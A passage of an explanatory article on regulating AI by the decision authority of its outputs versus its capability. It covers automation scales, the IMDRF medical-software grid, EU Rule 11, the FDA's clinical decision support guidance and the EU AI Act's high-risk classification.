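# Regulating AI by the decision authority of its outputs or by its capability

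## What does it mean to regulate AI by its decision authority?

Most laws on artificial intelligence (AI) sort systems into tiers and attach heavier duties to the higher ones, such as more testing and closer human supervision. Some lawmakers sort by whether a system's output informs a person, recommends an outcome, makes the decision or carries out an action. Others sort by how capable the underlying model is, usually measured by the amount of computation used to train it or by tests for dangerous abilities. The two methods can put the same product in very different tiers, because one model can do many jobs.

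Suppose a clinic uses a language model, a program that reads and writes text, in three ways. It summarises a patient's file before an appointment, uses the file to recommend a drug for the patient's blood pressure, and sends the order for the drug to the pharmacy. The model's capability is the same in all three uses because it has the same training, the same information about drugs and the same tendency to make mistakes. The uses differ in the model's *decision authority*, meaning how far its output settles what happens to someone. If the model leaves an allergy out of the summary, the doctor may still spot it in the file or ask the patient. If it overlooks the allergy when it places the order, the next person who could catch the mistake is the pharmacist or the patient.

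Four terms describe the steps. *Detection* is finding or flagging something, such as a blood-pressure reading that is too high. *Recommendation* is proposing what to do about it. A *decision* settles which option to take, and an *action* carries that option out. Decision and action are easy to confuse in software because a program can choose and act within the same second. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates them using the example of a payment. A decision occurs when a planning component adopts the model's text as its next step, and the control is a limit on what the planner may decide. An action occurs when a tool then runs with credentials that can move money, and the control is a check on the authority the caller holds at that moment. On this view, a system that passes the model's text straight to the tool as a command "has no governance at all", whatever filters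 surround the model. That is probably too strong, since a filter is some control, but the separation identifies distinct points where a lawmaker or an engineer can require a check.

The clinic example is close to a real case. In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system, made by the company Doctronic, covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Its authority increases in stages. Under the plan in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), physicians review the output for the first 250 patients. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every refill order and that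 the company expected to move to full automation soon.

The consequences of the model's output can change a good deal when doctors stop reviewing it, even if the model stays the same. According to early figures in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases over five months, and the reviewing physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so the figures are weak evidence of quality. Taken at face value, they mean that a doctor disagreed with about one recommended renewal in eleven. While doctors review the orders, they can act on that disagreement. Once they stop reviewing, the same recommendation becomes a renewed prescription unless the software refers the case to a human.

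Utah had to waive existing law to run the programme, and that law, though much older than AI, already regulates by decision authority. State and federal statutes limit prescribing to licensed professionals, as Perrone notes. A clerk needs no comparable licence to summarise the file.

### Four things a rule can grade

Besides decision authority, regulators can also classify AI systems by *stakes*, meaning how much harm a wrong output does and whether anyone can undo it. They can classify them by *field of use*, such as medicine, hiring or lending, or by *capability*, meaning what the model can do in any field.

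A system's decision authority often doesn't match the stakes of its task. A home heating controller has complete authority over the radiators because it acts without anyone's approval, but very little depends on it. A program that flags possible tumours for a radiologist makes no decisions, yet a patient can die if a tumour is missed. A rule that graded authority alone would put the heating controller in the higher tier. Field of use is the easiest of the four to check but also the crudest, since an appointment reminder and a drug-ordering program both belong to medicine.

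Most laws that people call "role-based" consider the stakes and the field as well as the authority of a system's output. Medical device regulators consider both how much weight the software's output carries and how serious the patient's condition is. The EU's AI Act first lists uses in sensitive fields, then considers how much a system influences the decision. A *role-based tier* is a level of legal duties that depends on what a system's output does in a decision, usually together with what is at stake.

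Capability is a separate matter, and *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in finance, gives the separation a formal shape. (An *agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as email, databases or payment accounts.) Let $D$ be the whole space of decisions. A filter $C_F$ removes whatever the rules forbid outright and leaves a smaller set, $D'$. Another filter, $A_F$, keeps only what this agent may do at present, given its role and the risk of the context. The result is the agent's effective decision space:

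$$EDS = A_F(C_F(D))$$

Inside the effective space, the agent may act without asking. If a choice is in $D'$ but outside the effective space, the agent must refer it to someone with more authority. The agent may not make a choice outside $D'$, even with approval. In the clinic, $D$ might contain every order the software is able to send, $D'$ might leave out opioids, and the effective space might hold only repeat prescriptions at an unchanged dose. A better model may enlarge $D$ or choose better within it, but it doesn't change the filters, which the clinic and the law control.

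Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, reach a similar conclusion by describing one agent at five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. The model, tools and computer stay the same at every level, and so does the request, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

- As *operator*, the user plans the work and calls on the agent for a search query or a summary.
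- As *collaborator*, the user divides the tasks with the agent and can take over its share at any time.
- As *consultant*, the user gives feedback and preferences, but may have no means of taking control directly.
- As *approver* and then *observer*, the user has less still to do.

These are sketches rather than experiments, but they show that a developer can set autonomy separately from capability. Developers may not do so, since people who pay for a capable agent presumably want it to do more without being asked. Feng and colleagues accept that capability may influence autonomy, but deny that autonomy has to follow from capability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define by the tools an agent can use. An agent that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

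Autonomy in this sense is close to decision authority, but it concerns how much the user takes part, while decision authority concerns the person the decision affects. The user may be another AI agent, so an "approver" need not be human. If a bank clerk follows a credit score every time, the scoring software has almost no autonomy because the clerk takes every action, but the score may still determine who gets a loan.

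Capability tests measure something different from decision authority. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of metrics and benchmarks, includes a five-level hierarchy from Ritchie and colleagues that runs from correct tool use, through planning and adaptability, to common-sense reasoning. An agent could reach the top level without having permission to do anything.

### Levels of automation

The practice of grading how much a machine decides comes from engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how humans remotely supervise partly autonomous undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. In the version that engineers usually cite, the human does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries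 out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, then informs the human always (7), only on request (8), or only if the program determines that it should (9). At level 10 the computer decides everything without the human.

A single scale of automation doesn't show which part of the work the machine is doing. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be automated to a different degree. An air traffic system might collect and analyse radar data with no human help and still leave every instruction to the controller. Acquiring and analysing information correspond roughly to detection in the vocabulary above. Choosing an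 action covers both recommendation and decision, and much of the ten-level scale divides up that one stage.

Regulators took an interest fairly early. The automation chapter of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, the FAA's *Automation* (2003), contains a table of levels from high to low. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, produced a shorter scale for AI in general. Its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) sets out four levels of "action autonomy", any of which could apply to the clinic's drug order, and traces them to a 1987 typology from aviation.

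| OECD level | What the system may do | The drug order |
|---|---|---|
| No-action autonomy | It cannot act on its output, which a person uses or disregards at will | The doctor reads the suggestion and writes the order |
| Low | It acts if a person agrees | The order goes out when the doctor clicks "approve" |
| Medium | It acts unless a person vetoes | The order goes out in an hour unless the doctor stops it |
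| High | It acts without human involvement | The order goes straight to the pharmacy |

The framework also covers systems that combine several tasks. One of its examples is a fraud detector that freezes a bank account without first sending anyone a recommendation.

An OECD survey suggests that people often disagree about where a system belongs on such a scale. Each of 151 people classified one of seven systems in full. Average agreement was 56% on the level of autonomy and 70% on risks to human rights and democratic values, with three possible answers for each. The OECD concluded that specific applications were easier to classify than general ones, but this pattern did not hold for autonomy, where the 26 people who classified a credit-scoring system agreed less than those who classified a voice assistant. These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to base legal duties on the scale,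 though the respondents were mostly judging other people's products, and a company ought to know its own better.

Another difficulty is that a general-purpose model's autonomy can depend on what it is connected to. In a presentation of the framework, the OECD (2022) rated GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, as having low autonomy because a person has to act to use its text. (By the definitions in the table, "no-action" seems the better fit.) The low-autonomy rating holds for GPT-3 as a text generator, but would no longer hold if someone connected the unchanged model to a payment account.

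### Fixing the tier before anyone uses the system

An engineer can adjust a machine's level of authority after watching it work, but a regulator often has to act sooner. Testing and technical documentation protect patients only if the company does them before the product reaches the clinic, so the company must be able to work out the product's tier in advance. Because the authority a system actually exercises shows only in use, lawmakers need a proxy for it that exists when the product is sold.

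In the EU that stand-in is the *intended purpose*, a concept from product safety law, according to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*. It means the use the provider intends for the system, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The AI Act's text, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also defines the parties involved. A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The clinic is a deployer, the firm whose name is on the prescribing software is the system's provider, and the company that trained the language model inside it may be a different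 provider.

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training produces) and their architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Decision authority is then a property of systems, since nothing in the trained parameters determines whether an output goes to a doctor's screen or to a pharmacy. Capability belongs largely to the model. A Chinese court drew the same distinction when it convicted the developers of an app, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them and not with the maker of the underlying model, because components of the system had elicited the output. The distinction is not always so clear, and Sun and colleagues found official definitions of the two terms ambiguous and inconsistent, especially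 at the boundary between them.

Intended purpose has an obvious weakness, because the provider writes it and also assesses, under the supervision of national authorities, which tier it leads to. A company could describe a powerful product modestly. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) partly prevent this. They treat a system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses. Ruling out a use in the terms of service will not help a company whose marketing promotes it. A deployer that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties.

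Adding a human reviewer does not lower the tier either. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the same draft as saying that human involvement does not change a system's purpose or area of use, and so does not affect whether it is high-risk. This keeps the tier stable, but the tier does not fully reflect the authority that the clinic's patients experience. If doctors gradually stop reading the recommendations they approve, the software gains authority, but its documented purpose and tier stay the same.

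A law can grade both the uses of AI and the models themselves. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, according to Tristan Marcelin's European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026). A *general-purpose AI model* can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into many different systems, so it has no single purpose to classify. The Act identifies the strongest of these models by their "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record, and it uses training compute as a working threshold. When a clinic's prescribing software is built on a general-purpose model, the model rules can apply to the company that trained the model and the system rules to the firm that sells the software.

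The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. After a postponement in 2026, the rules for high-risk systems in the listed fields will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

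## How do medical device rules grade software by what its output does?

Medical device regulators were grading software by the role of its output ten years before the EU adopted its AI Act. Many of them belong to the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group that tries to align national rules. The IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) contains a nine-cell grid for grading software that has a medical purpose and is not part of a hardware device. A phone app that analyses pictures of moles is one example. The forum offered the grid as a common vocabulary and left each country to fit it to its own law. The EU has since based its software rule on the grid, but the United States has been reluctant to use it.

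### The nine cells

A product's place in the grid depends on what its output contributes to a healthcare decision and on how serious the patient's condition is. The forum distinguishes three kinds of contribution:

- Software *informs* clinical management if its output will not trigger an immediate or near-term action. It may list treatment options or gather a patient's results in one place.
- Software *drives* clinical management if its output guides the next test or treatment. It may help a doctor towards a diagnosis, sort patients by urgency or pick up early signs of a disease.
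- Software *treats or diagnoses* if its output leads to action at once or soon. It may deliver therapy through a connected device, or it may diagnose, screen for or detect a disease.

The condition also has three levels:

- In a *critical* condition, accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to prevent death, long-term disability or another serious decline. The patient may be fragile, and the user may have no time to reflect on the output.
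- In a *serious* condition, accuracy is vital to avoid unnecessary procedures such as a biopsy, or timely treatment matters to prevent lasting harm. The disease progresses moderately and is often curable, and the user normally has time to notice a mistake.
- In a *non-serious* condition, accuracy is important but not critical. The disease progresses slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

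A serious condition counts as critical if lay people use the software without professional support. The two scales together give four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest).

| Condition | Inform | Drive | Treat or diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

Category IV includes software that reads brain scans in acute stroke so that doctors can tell a clot from a bleed before giving a clot-dissolving drug. A program that plans radiation treatment for a tumour is in category III because it aids treatment without determining it. Category II includes heart-rate analysis that helps a clinician diagnose an irregular rhythm, and category I includes programs that store blood pressure readings for later review.

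If each scale runs from 1 to 3, a short formula reproduces all nine cells:

$$\text{category} = \max(1,\ \text{role} + \text{condition} - 2)$$

One step up in role therefore counts for as much as one step up in seriousness. Software that treats a mild complaint gets the same category as software that lists options for a patient who may die. This equivalence is a convention that may not hold medically, but a manufacturer can apply it in a minute.

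The columns only partly match the sequence from detection to action. They separate weak advice from strong advice well, but they hardly separate strong advice from action. Software that detects a disease belongs in the highest column, because a positive finding usually leads someone to act. Software that acts without anyone's approval belongs there too. One of the forum's examples is an app that listens for interrupted breathing during sleep and sounds a tone to wake the sleeper. No one reviews the app's output before it takes effect, yet the app shares a column with software that shows a diagnosis to a doctor.

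The grid doesn't take capability into account, so software that reads stroke scans stays in category IV even if it becomes more accurate. The forum lists many other factors that affect patient safety, including the complexity of the model, the strength of the clinical evidence, how much users rely on the output and whether they can spot an error. It leaves most of these out of the category because they can't be determined from a statement of intended use.

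*Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (IMDRF, 2025), known as N81, supplements the forum's 2014 grid, known as N12, without changing any of its cells. N81 covers more software, including programs inside hardware devices, and lists varying degrees of autonomy as a source of risk. Its main addition is a fuller statement of intended use. Besides the medical purpose, disease, patients and users, the maker should describe the setting, any circumstances that rule out use, and how the software's inputs and outputs fit into clinical work. Under N81, two otherwise identical products are distinct devices if their makers intend them for different contexts.

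### How the grid became Rule 11

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. A device's class determines its safety and performance requirements and its route to market, as the Irish regulator, the HPRA, explains in *Qualification and classification of medical devices*. Makers of class I software can generally declare compliance themselves. Makers of software in higher classes need an assessment by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check devices.

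Rule 11, in an annex to the regulation, assigns software to these classes:

- Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa. It moves to IIb if those decisions may cause a serious decline in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they may cause death or an irreversible decline.
- Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa. It moves to IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
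- All other medical software is in class I.

Rule 11's wording barely distinguishes between the roles an output can play. Information that a doctor glances at and information that settles the treatment are both "information which is used to take decisions". The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of member-state representatives, brings back the three roles in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), which describes Rule 11 as mirroring the IMDRF's work and maps the IMDRF's categories onto the rule's classes. Category IV corresponds to class III, category III to class IIb, and categories II and I to class IIa, so six of the nine cells in the IMDRF's table share a class.

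The MDCG's mapping does not always agree with Rule 11. The MDCG puts software that ranks chemotherapy options for a patient in class IIa, because it only informs the treatment of a critical disease. But a wrong choice of chemotherapy can kill, so the literal wording of Rule 11 points to class III. The guidance is not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle which class applies.

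Decision authority makes a larger difference under Rule 22, which puts certain devices that both diagnose and treat in class III. The MDCG's example is a therapy program for depression. The program is in class III if it adapts the treatment in response to its own diagnosis, but in class IIa if a specialist chooses the treatment after seeing its output. Having a specialist decide thus lowers the class by two steps, whereas under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, a provider cannot lower a system's classification by adding a reviewer.

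The pending *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (European Commission, 2025), published on 16 December 2025, would amend Rule 11. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, an EU evaluation had found "unnecessary up-classification" of software, particularly where a tool contributed only indirectly to a clinical decision or had little effect on patients. A Commission official told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that the aim was to match the class more closely to clinical risk.

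Lawyers disagree about how much the amendment would change. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) lists software among the products that would move to lower classes. Covington expects that more software could fall into class I and so avoid review by a notified body, which might also take some AI products out of the AI Act's high-risk class. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* instead describes the amendment as largely confirming that almost all medical software belongs in class IIa or above.

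The European Parliament's health committee has kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' position would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Its members sell such checks, but the warning may still be right. Rule 11 applies as it stands until the legislators agree on a text.

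### The American line between support and device

The US Congress drew a line where the IMDRF had drawn a grid. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 takes some *clinical decision support*, meaning software that helps professionals make decisions about patients, out of the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet four criteria, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026):

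1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on it.

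Only the third and fourth criteria concern decision authority. The first two concern input data, and software that fails either of them is a device regardless of the other criteria. For example, a program that measures a nodule on a scan is a device, however modest its advice. Software that analyses a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is also a device, because the stream counts as a pattern, whereas a single blood glucose result counts as medical information. Software that advises patients fails the third criterion.

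The FDA's draft guidance on these criteria drew on the IMDRF's framework. The National Law Review reported that the final 2022 version dropped the framework. The current text only refers readers to the 2014 grid for more on risk categories.

The 2022 version also took a strict view of what counts as a recommendation. It treated software that gave a doctor one specific answer "rather than a list of options" as a device (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chair of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute and was holding back useful software. McCarty describes the pushback as a record in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* (2026).

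The rule about lists gave developers an odd incentive to include worse options. If a guideline named one suitable drug for a patient, a program that showed only that drug was a device, but a program that added a second, worse option might escape regulation. The longer list would nominally leave more to the doctor's judgement, but it would hardly make the patient safer.

### What changed in January 2026

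The FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The four criteria are the same because they are set by statute. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. If only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA will exercise *enforcement discretion*. The software is still legally a device, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements.

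In one of the FDA's examples, software recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. Another tool predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease. A third assigns patients with chronic back pain to one pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon. This regulatory treatment would no longer apply to the antibiotic tool if it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, or to the back-pain tool if it handled injuries that might need immediate care.

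Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". This matters because the examples apply the phrase broadly. In the back-pain example, at least two pathways exist and the software picks one, so its output includes the judgement that only one suits this patient. If that is enough, any program that recommends a single option could qualify, as long as it meets the other criteria.

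The second change, described in Jones Day's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026), moves urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. Under the 2022 text, software for time-critical use failed the third criterion. The FDA now asks whether the professional has time to review the basis for the advice. This limits the new leniency, which excuses a failure of the third criterion but not of the fourth. At a town hall in March, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official applied the test to a tool that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. The tool has one appropriate output, but the doctor has too little time to consider its basis, so the tool remains under FDA oversight. The official added that some predictions of harm within 24 hours could still pass, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device.

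Regulators can disagree about what is urgent. The IMDRF puts a program that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose in category II because it considers the condition not normally time-critical. The FDA describes such a calculator in nearly identical words but treats its use as time-critical.

The FDA considers urgency partly because of *automation bias*, people's tendency to follow a machine's output even when the evidence or their own judgement should stop them. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or may miss a problem because the software did not flag it. The FDA holds that this bias grows when people have no time to weigh other information.

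For less urgent decisions, the FDA relies on makers to explain their software. It recommends that they describe in plain language the software's inputs, its method, the data they used and the results of validation studies. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data. A product built on a large language model can meet the fourth criterion if it lets doctors review its advice independently in this way. But the FDA has no specific recommendations on which usability tests would show that doctors can do so, so a maker may rely on an explanation that no one has tested on doctors.

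Gonzalez and Newberger report that FDA Commissioner Makary presented the guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and that the agency did not ask for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. DocNotes' blog post *Clinical Decision Support* (2026) takes them more seriously. It agrees that clinicians should understand the advice they get, but objects that sophisticated logic can now escape oversight if the maker frames it as "support", avoids urgent uses and explains it well enough. It argues that the quality of explanations will vary in practice.

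That objection seems stronger for some products than for others. A doctor can check a program that applies a settled guideline with one answer by looking up the guideline. But if the program uses a statistical model to predict risk, the doctor may see every input and still have no independent way to tell whether a predicted risk of 12% should have been 20%.

### One sepsis tool in three roles

Suppose a company builds a tool that uses a hospital patient's vital signs and laboratory results to score the likelihood of sepsis from 0 to 100. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs urgent treatment. The condition is critical in every version of the product, so the category depends only on the role of the score.

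| Intended use of the score | IMDRF category | EU class | US treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| It appears in the patient's record as background, and staff may consult it | II (inform) | IIa | Probably a device, with some room for enforcement discretion |
| It sets off an alert that tells staff to assess the patient and consider treatment | III (drive) | IIb | Device |
| It gives a diagnosis of sepsis on which staff start treatment | IV (diagnose) | III | Device |

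The tool in the first row is a device in the EU even as a background display, because its score adds information for diagnosis. According to the MDCG, an intensive-care record system that only stores and transfers vital signs is not a device, but a module that adds such information or generates alarms is. If the maker sells the tool for continuous surveillance of vital signs in intensive care, the monitoring part of Rule 11 puts it in class IIb, because the strictest applicable rule prevails.

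In the US, the FDA might exercise enforcement discretion over the background version if it used only occasional measurements and a single score was clinically appropriate. Doctors would still need enough time to review the basis for the score, and it is doubtful that they would have it with sepsis. If the software analysed hourly readings, it would probably also fail the first criterion, because the FDA treats hourly pulse and oxygen measurements as a pattern.

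*FDA Releases Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2022) records that the regulation of sepsis warnings made headlines when the FDA issued its 2022 guidance. These warnings remain regulated under the 2026 guidance. Software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm still fails the third and fourth criteria, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision.

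The evidence a maker must provide also depends on the software's role. Under the EU regulation, a notified body can check the technical documents for a sample of a maker's class IIa or IIb products, but it must examine them for every class III device. Class III devices also need a clinical investigation (a study of the device in people), with some exceptions. The regulation requires clinical evidence for each medical claim, so what the maker has to prove depends on the claim. For the background score, it might be enough to show that patients with higher scores develop sepsis more often. For the alert, the maker would also need to show that it comes early enough to change treatment and doesn't sound so often that nurses stop responding. For the diagnosis, the maker would have to compare the tool's answers with an accepted standard and report how many cases it missed.

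All this can happen without any change to the algorithm. If the company then connected the tool to the pharmacy so that a high score automatically ordered antibiotics, the tool would stay in category IV and class III. It was already there when it gave a diagnosis for a doctor to read, and the grid has no higher cell for software that acts on its own output.

### How much the wording is worth

Like the AI Act, device rules have the weakness that the maker writes the statement of purpose. The IMDRF acknowledges that its scheme relies on that statement being accurate and complete. The sepsis company could lower its product's classification from class III to class IIa by replacing "identifies patients with sepsis" with "summarises physiological data for the clinician's consideration". Classifications in the MDCG's examples also depend on such wording. An app that detects abnormal heartbeats and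 informs a physician is in class IIb if its maker intends the information to guide the diagnosis.

Several things limit how far a company can lower its software's grade through labelling. In EU device law, as under the AI Act, the maker's marketing counts towards the intended purpose. In the US, the software's functions count along with its labelling and claims, as JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* explains. A company contradicts its own label if it calls its score background information but programs the software to page a doctor urgently. Hospitals also presumably buy sepsis tools for early warnings, so a company that disclaims that use would find its tool harder to sell.

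Makers also gain less from cautious wording in the EU than in the US. In the EU, it can lower the class of most decision-support software only as far as IIa, where a notified body still has to assess the product. The EU's evaluation criticised the broad reach of class IIa as up-classification, but that reach also protects against makers understating what their software does. If the pending revision opens class I to more decision-support software, makers will gain more from cautious wording because they could then avoid the notified body. In the US, such wording can already take a product out of device law if the product's inputs and functions fit the description.

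None of these checks covers how a hospital uses the software. Managers might decide that any score above 70 should start treatment, even though the maker sold the score as background. The score would then drive care, but under the IMDRF's scheme its category comes up for review only when the maker changes the product and its stated use. A general-purpose chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose is not a medical device in the EU at all, even if doctors ask it about sepsis every day, because the MDCG does not count the risk of harm as a criterion for qualifying.

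## How does the EU AI Act take account of a system's role in a decision?

Software that needs a notified body under EU device law will usually be high-risk under the AI Act if it counts as AI. The device class of the hospital's sepsis tool therefore largely determines whether it is high-risk. But no product law classifies the software that assesses benefit claims, ranks job applicants or marks exams. For systems like these, the EU's legislators listed sensitive uses and exempted some systems that have little influence on the decision. This exemption, which is narrower than it first appears, is the main way decision authority affects the classification.

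### Five questions

A provider can work out whether its system is high-risk by answering five questions in order:

1. Is it an AI system as the Act defines one? If not, the Act does not apply.
2. Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment (Article 6(1))? If so, it is high-risk.
3. If not, does its intended purpose include one of the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses (Article 6(2))? If not, it is not high-risk.
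4. Does it meet one of the four conditions of the *Article 6(3) filter*, which exempts some systems in listed uses?
5. Does it profile people? If so, it cannot use the filter and is high-risk.

The same test fits in one line of logic:

$$H = A \land \big(P \lor (L \land (\lnot F \lor R))\big)$$

An AI system is high-risk if it falls under the product rule. It is also high-risk if it has a listed use and either fails the filter or profiles people. The system's influence on a decision directly affects only whether it passes the filter.

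The Act's definition of an AI system leaves out some software with a great deal of authority. To meet the definition, a system must infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission points out in its draft guidelines that not every automated decision-making system does this. A program that refuses benefits by applying fixed rules written by officials may therefore fall outside the Act, even if nobody reviews its refusals.

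The product rule depends mostly on what happens if the system fails. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that legislators narrowed the rule in July 2026. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft guidelines, gives the example of a program that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The program is meant to save energy, but it may still be a safety component because a fault could produce carbon monoxide. The filter doesn't apply to products, so a system's role matters here only if it is already a factor in the product law, as it is for medical software under Rule 11.

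Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area are high-risk. For example, the list includes risk assessment and pricing for health and life insurance but not for car insurance.

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not separate recommendations from decisions. In public benefits, it covers both evaluating whether someone is eligible and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming the benefit. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that analyses a claim for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler, and one that generates the eligibility decision itself. A system that only evaluates eligibility is high-risk even if it has no part in granting the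 benefit. The IMDRF's grid would put comparable medical products in different columns.

### What high-risk status requires

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, meet quality criteria for its data and write technical documentation. The system must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose, log events automatically and come with instructions that state its accuracy. Before selling the system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark (the EU's sign of conformity) and, for most listed uses, register it in an EU database. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years and any logs under its control for at least six months.

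One of these duties, human oversight under Article 14, depends partly on decision authority. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A system that recommends and one that decides may therefore need different safeguards even if they are in the same class. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. They must also stay alert to automation bias, particularly with systems that provide information or recommendations.

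For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

A provider that successfully uses the filter avoids all of this. It only has to document its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system. The Act has no intermediate tier for systems with moderate influence, so a lot of money can depend on whether a task counts as "preparatory".

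### The four conditions of the filter

The filter is meant to exempt systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. *Material influence* means an effect on the substance of the decision, and thereby on its outcome, whether a human or a machine decides. A system has to meet only one of the four conditions, and the provider doesn't have to assess harm separately. Because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights, the European Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly.

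A system may perform a **narrow procedural task**, such as converting, filing or sorting material, if it makes no value judgement about the material. For example, it may sort school applications by the grade each pupil has applied for, or scan visa files, place the documents in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. A system that labels documents "useful" or "less useful", or scores them, does not qualify because it influences what the official will consider. The Commission would also allow a system that detects incomplete forms so that the office can return them. Returning a form can affect the applicant by delaying the application, but detecting an empty box requires no judgement about that person.

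One condition covers systems that improve finished human work. A person must already have completed an activity and produced a result, which the system may refine without changing anyone's rights or economic position. In one example, managers at a consultancy write and rate promotion reports. An AI writing assistant then clarifies the language and flags wording that may be biased, and the managers check the revised text. The Commission distinguishes improving a result from reviewing it, so a system that examines a decision and offers a substantially different one does not meet the condition.

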